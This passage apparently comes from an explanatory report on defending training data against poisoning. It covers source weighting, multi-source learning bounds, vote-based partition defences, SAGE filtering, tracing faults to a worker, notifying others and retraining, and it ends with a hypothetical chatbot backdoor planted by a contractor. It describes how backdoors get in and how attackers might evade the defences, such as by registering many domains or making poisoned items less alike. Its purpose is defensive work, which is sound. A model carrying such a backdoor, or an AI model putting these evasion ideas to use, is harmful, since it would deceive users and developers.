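The first part shifts weight towards sources that resemble the trusted set, and the second spreads it over many items, since a model trained on only a few is less reliable. λ sets the balance between them. Konstantinov and Lampert prove a limit on the error of a model trained this way. The limit rises with the weighted average discrepancy, so bad sources do little damage if their weights are low.

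They tested the method on animal photographs split into 60 groups of 500. They treated one group as trusted and corrupted up to 59 others in crude ways, such as shuffling labels or blurring pictures. With 50 groups corrupted, the method did significantly better than training on all the data in 468 of 510 comparisons and never did significantly worse.

A few poisoned examples among many good ones would barely affect the weights. If 9% of a worker's examples are poisoned and the rest are typical, a model's error rate on his work can differ from its rate on typical work by at most nine percentage points, apart from sampling noise. The error rates for two honest workers who write about different subjects could easily differ by more than that.

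Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) do not use a trusted set in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*. They assume N sources with m items each. Honest sources draw their items independently from the same distribution, so their data differ only by chance. An attacker controls a share α < 1/2 of the sources, can see all the data and can coordinate the corrupt sources.

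Their method keeps a source only if its discrepancy from at least half of the others is small. Honest sources pass because they resemble each other and form a majority. A corrupt source can pass only by resembling at least one honest source, which limits the harm it can do. If k sources are honest, then with high probability the trained model's error exceeds the lowest achievable error by no more than about

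1/√(km) + α/√m

The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The first term is what the developer could expect from the honest data alone, and the second is added because the developer doesn't know which sources are honest.

Many independent sources can help more than many items from one source because the developer can compare the sources. If an attacker can alter a fixed share of the items in a single dataset, collecting more data the same way does not bring the error down to the minimum. A developer who merges the sources into one dataset loses this advantage. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that, in the worst case and however much data is available, any method that merges the sources has more than a 5% chance of an error above α/(8(1 − α)), where α is the share of sources that are corrupt. If a fifth of the sources are corrupt, this threshold is about 3%.

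The benefit of adding sources depends on how many of the new ones are corrupt. The table applies the formula to four cases. The formula leaves out constants, so the totals are useful only for comparison.

| Sources | Items from each | Corrupt sources | 1/√(km) | α/√m | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 5 | 0.0047 | 0.0032 | 0.0079 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 5 | 0.0014 | 0.0003 | 0.0017 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 50 | 0.0015 | 0.0032 | 0.0047 |
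| 50 | 10,000 | 5 | 0.0015 | 0.0010 | 0.0025 |

If the number of corrupt sources stays at five, using ten times as many sources cuts the total by more than three-quarters. If attackers also corrupt a tenth of the new sources, the second term doesn't improve. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that every method has a limit of this kind. When the corrupt share is fixed, adding sources can't bring the error down to the minimum unless each source also supplies more items.

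The guarantee covers average error on ordinary inputs, so it can hold even if the model has a backdoor whose trigger almost never occurs in those inputs.

### One attacker with many domains

The guarantee holds even if corrupt sources cooperate, as long as they remain a minority. On the web, an attacker can create a majority. Suppose the developer counts each domain as a source and has 1,000 honest ones. An attacker who registers 1,001 more and fills them with similar text controls over half. The attacker's sites then pass the comparison because they resemble each other, and the method may discard the honest sites because they differ from most of the others.

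If the developer counted owners instead, the same attacker would be one source among 1,001. Shared registration dates, servers, advertising accounts or text can suggest that domains have a common owner. A careful attacker can avoid these signs, so it is safer to treat all domains without an identified owner as a single source, with one weight and one limit. This is unfair to honest bloggers, but an attacker gains nothing by registering more domains.

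The theory also assumes that honest sources all supply the same mix of material, which isn't true on the web. An encyclopedia differs from a cooking forum, and the only Khmer news site in a collection would look like an outlier. If none of the fifty workers has several accounts, the theory fits them better, because they follow the same instructions.

A simpler protection is to limit how many items each owner may contribute. With a limit of 10 documents, an attacker would need 25 apparently separate owners to place 250. But the developer would need at least 15.5 million owners to fill a corpus of 155 million documents, so such a low limit is impractical for a crawl. A limit is more realistic for purchased data. If 1,000 people wrote 50 examples each, no single worker could supply 90 poisoned examples, although the vendor would have many more people to supervise.

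### Voting over separately trained models

A vote among models can protect against poisoning even when a prompt contains the trigger. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into non-overlapping groups, trains a separate model on each, and uses the answer most models choose. It assigns each item to a group by the item's hash, so adding one poisoned item can affect only one model.

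Their method doesn't use source records, but a developer could adapt it by putting everything from one owner into the same group. Assigning examples individually to 50 groups would spread one worker's 90 poisoned examples across about 42 of them, while keeping that worker's examples together would confine the poison to one. The software should choose the group from the owner's identity and a secret number, so that attackers can't pick their groups and existing sources stay in theirs when a new one is added.

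Suppose 50 models vote 40 to 10 for an answer. By corrupting a group, an attacker can at most switch one vote from the winner to its rival, which narrows the gap by two. After 14 corrupted groups, the answer still wins by 26 to 24. A fifteenth would produce a tie. In general, an answer with n₁ votes against n₂ for its closest rival survives

⌊(n₁ − n₂ − 1)/2⌋

corrupted groups even if ties go to the rival. The brackets mean rounding down. The number of poisoned items in a corrupted group makes no difference, because its model has only one vote. But an attacker who owns many domains under different names could get into 15 groups quite easily.

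Splitting the data this way lowers accuracy because each model learns from only a small part of it. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs, Levine and Feizi's 50 models were right 70.2% of the time, and for half of the test pictures the guarantee covered nine added or removed training images. With 250 models, accuracy fell to 55.7% and the guarantee covered only five. On handwritten digits, which are easier to learn, 1,200 models were right 95.9% of the time, and the guarantee covered 448 changes.

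*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) tested the method on a harder task, sorting 1.28 million shrunken photographs into 1,000 categories.

| | One model | 3 groups | 16 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 52.5% | 35.9% | 18.3% |
| Total training time | 5.3 hours | 3.7 hours | 2.9 hours |
| Time to classify 50,000 pictures | 13.6 seconds | 26.6 seconds | 77.9 seconds |
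| Success of a backdoor with 32 poisoned images | 70.3% | 54.2% | 22.5% |
| Success of the same backdoor with 384 poisoned images | 98.3% | 97.6% | 97.3% |

Training took less time because Wang and Feizi made each model smaller as they added groups. With 16 groups, the guarantee covers fewer than ten poisoned images, so the partial protection against 32 went beyond the guarantee. This was probably because each model was trained on only about two of them. With 384 poisoned images, each model was trained on about 24, and the protection almost disappeared.

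*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the guarantee somewhat by using each piece of data to train several models instead of one. Much larger gains may be impossible. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the models learn as efficiently as possible from limited data, but this rests on an unproven conjecture.

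These results come from image classifiers, and this method would be harder to use on a chatbot. Two models rarely write the same answer word for word, so counting identical answers wouldn't work. The models could vote on each next token instead, but all 50 would have to run for every token, and each would have learned from only about three million of the developer's 155 million documents. Voting suits the filter model better, because that model only decides whether to keep a page. A company could fine-tune each of 50 small grader models on pages graded by different people, so a contractor who corrupted one grader would control one vote in 50.

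### Starting from verified examples

Many defences need trusted examples, including Baracaldo and colleagues' first method and Konstantinov and Lampert's weights. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) lists several that use between 100 and 10,000 clean examples, which are expensive to verify. Its own method uses 22 examples: two clean pictures from each of ten categories and two pictures that an expert has confirmed as poisoned.

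A separate model, trained on a different collection, first converts every picture into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists. SAGE then compares each unverified picture with the 22 verified ones and gives more weight to the most similar ones. If the poisoned examples among the verified pictures receive at least half of the total weight, SAGE removes the unverified picture.

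In tests on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned pictures among 50,000, SAGE found an average of at least 480 of them for each of three attacks that work without a trigger. It removed at most 2% of the data, although between a third and a half of the removed pictures were clean. The attacks then succeeded in at most 5% of trials. SAGE was less effective against four backdoors, which worked 90% to 94% of the time without a defence and 13% to 46% of the time with SAGE.

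The method relies on there being no poisoned examples among those marked as clean, and Han and colleagues did not test what happens when one is poisoned. They cite Zeng and colleagues, who found that five earlier defences failed badly when less than 1% of the supposedly clean set was poisoned. One of the five did worse than random guessing when a single picture in 100 was poisoned.

Such a mistake is quite likely when poison is common and hard to see. If 1% of pictures are poisoned and inspectors recognise only 14% of those, a set of 100 pictures they judge clean has about a 58% chance of containing at least one poisoned picture, and a set of 20 has a 16% chance. A developer can reduce the risk by having its own staff write the reference examples and recording who wrote each one. The examples should also cover every category. When Han and colleagues picked clean examples at random instead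 of two from each category, SAGE discarded between 1,500 and 2,200 clean pictures.

An attacker could try to evade SAGE by making the poisoned items less like each other. Han and colleagues did not test this, and they say the method would need separate evaluation on anything other than pictures. SAGE also needs some confirmed poisoned items to start from, which a developer may not have before discovering an attack.

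### Tracing a fault to its source

Once developers discover a fault, they know which behaviour to look for. If the trigger is an unusual phrase, they can search the training data for it and sort the matches by source. If they have prompts that produce the fault but don't know what triggers it, they can compare models trained with and without certain sources. Baracaldo and colleagues made this kind of comparison using overall accuracy, but here developers can measure how often the fault occurs, which can reveal a backdoor even when the model answers ordinary prompts well.

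The developer can find one culprit among fifty workers in six rounds, without removing workers one at a time. It fine-tunes a model on the work of 25, checks whether the fault appears, and keeps halving the group that includes the culprit. The developer should replace the examples it leaves out with clean ones, because the backdoor that Clarke and colleagues studied appeared only when the training set also contained clean data. It should also repeat runs with different random seeds, because chance strongly affected results near the threshold in Pallakonda and colleagues' experiments.

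Halving can fail if several workers each supplied part of the poison, because neither half may contain enough of it to produce the fault. Comparing models is also far too expensive for pretraining data, because each comparison would require pretraining another large model, so the developer has to rely on searching the text and the records.

The records should also let the developer trace an item to everything that used it. A poisoned example may have trained a model that later graded web pages or wrote examples for another model, and the developer needs to find those pages and examples too. It can't rely on reading them, since harmless-looking answers can pass on a preference.

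### Notifying others

Other organisations may hold the same data. The developer should notify the supplier, anyone it has passed the data to, and users of the affected models. The notice should identify the items by number and hash so recipients can search their own copies automatically. Recipients who have reformatted the data will also need the text or a distinctive part of it. Publishing a trigger immediately would let anyone use it, so it is sensible to tell affected developers privately first and give them time to act.

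Correcting a dataset at its source doesn't change copies that people have already downloaded. The makers of LAION-5B released a cleaned version but couldn't remove the old one from other people's computers. Warnings about models spread poorly too. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, most of the models fine-tuned from one flagged classifier kept its unsafe file format. A supplier that records which customers received each batch can at least contact them directly.

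### Removing the data and repairing the model

Deleting poisoned data from storage doesn't change a model already trained on it. The surest remedy is to go back to a version of the model saved before training on the poisoned data began, and train again without the suspect source. If the poison was in purchased fine-tuning examples, that version is the pretrained model, so the developer has to repeat only the fine-tuning and any later training.

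Damage from poisoned pretraining data is much harder to undo. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through the training run, the first will appear, on average, after about 0.4% of it, so almost no saved version of the model will be clean and the developer would have to repeat nearly the whole run. If the developer had split its sources into 50 groups, trained a separate model on each group and combined the models' outputs by vote, it would have to retrain only the model that used the poisoned source.

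Removing some of the poison may be enough if what remains is less than the attack needs. In a test on a larger image collection, SAGE found about half of the 250 poisoned pictures, and the attack's success rate fell from 30% to 10%. A developer that finds 200 of 250 poisoned documents leaves 50, fewer than the 100 that failed to implant Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor. However, the developer can't know how many it has missed.

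Repairing the existing model takes less computation than retraining it, but the experiments already described had mixed results. Training aimed at the planted behaviour almost eliminated Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor. General training on clean data weakened the brand preference planted by Graf and colleagues, but Hu and colleagues' command-running backdoor still worked after it. Training on correct medical answers did not significantly reduce the harmful advice from Alber and colleagues' models.

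A repaired model may also pass a test without being safe. If staff train it to respond properly to the one trigger they know, it may still respond badly to a variation of that trigger or to another that nobody has discovered. A targeted repair is therefore a reasonable temporary measure while the developer retrains the model, or a last resort when it can't afford to.

### An incident with and without item records

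Suppose a customer reports that the developer's chatbot answers in German whenever a prompt contains a certain product code. One of the vendor's fifty workers, number 17, planted 90 examples containing that code among his 1,000. The table compares what the developer can do if each example carries a worker number and if it carries only the vendor's name.

| Day | Task | With a record for each example | With a record for the purchase only |
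|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirm the fault and restrict the chatbot | Staff reproduce it and block prompts containing the code | The same |
| 2 | Search for the code | 90 matches, all from worker 17 | 90 matches, author unknown |
| 3 | Quarantine suspect data | Worker 17's 1,000 examples, and any he reviewed | All 50,000 examples, or only the 90 matches |
| 3 | Find what else used the data | Two models and a batch of generated examples | Staff ask each team what it remembers |
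| 4 | Notify the vendor | Item numbers, hashes and the worker's number | Copies of the 90 matches |
| 5 | Find other affected customers | The vendor looks up who else received his work | The vendor has to search every delivery |
| 6 to 8 | Fine-tune again from the pretrained model | On the other 49,000 examples, if he reviewed none of them | On 49,910 examples, or after buying a new set |
| 9 | Test the new model | With the code, variations of it and his other unusual phrases | With the code and variations of it |

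Without worker numbers, the developer must either discard all 50,000 examples, most of them good, or delete only the 90 it can identify. Deleting the 90 would fix the reported fault, but if worker 17 had planted a second trigger in another 90 examples, the retrained model would learn it again. With worker numbers, the developer can remove all of worker 17's examples, including any that contain a second trigger nobody has found.

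A worker number identifies an account, but the account's owner may not have poisoned the data. Someone may have stolen the worker's password, or a reviewer may have changed the answers after the worker submitted them. The developer can quarantine the examples immediately, but the vendor should check its logs before accusing the worker.

If the poison had instead come from comments on 250 websites, the records would list 250 owners who had done nothing wrong. The developer could still find the pages by searching for the shared product code, and could remove the comments without banning the sites. But it would then have to repeat almost all of the pretraining or rely on a targeted repair.
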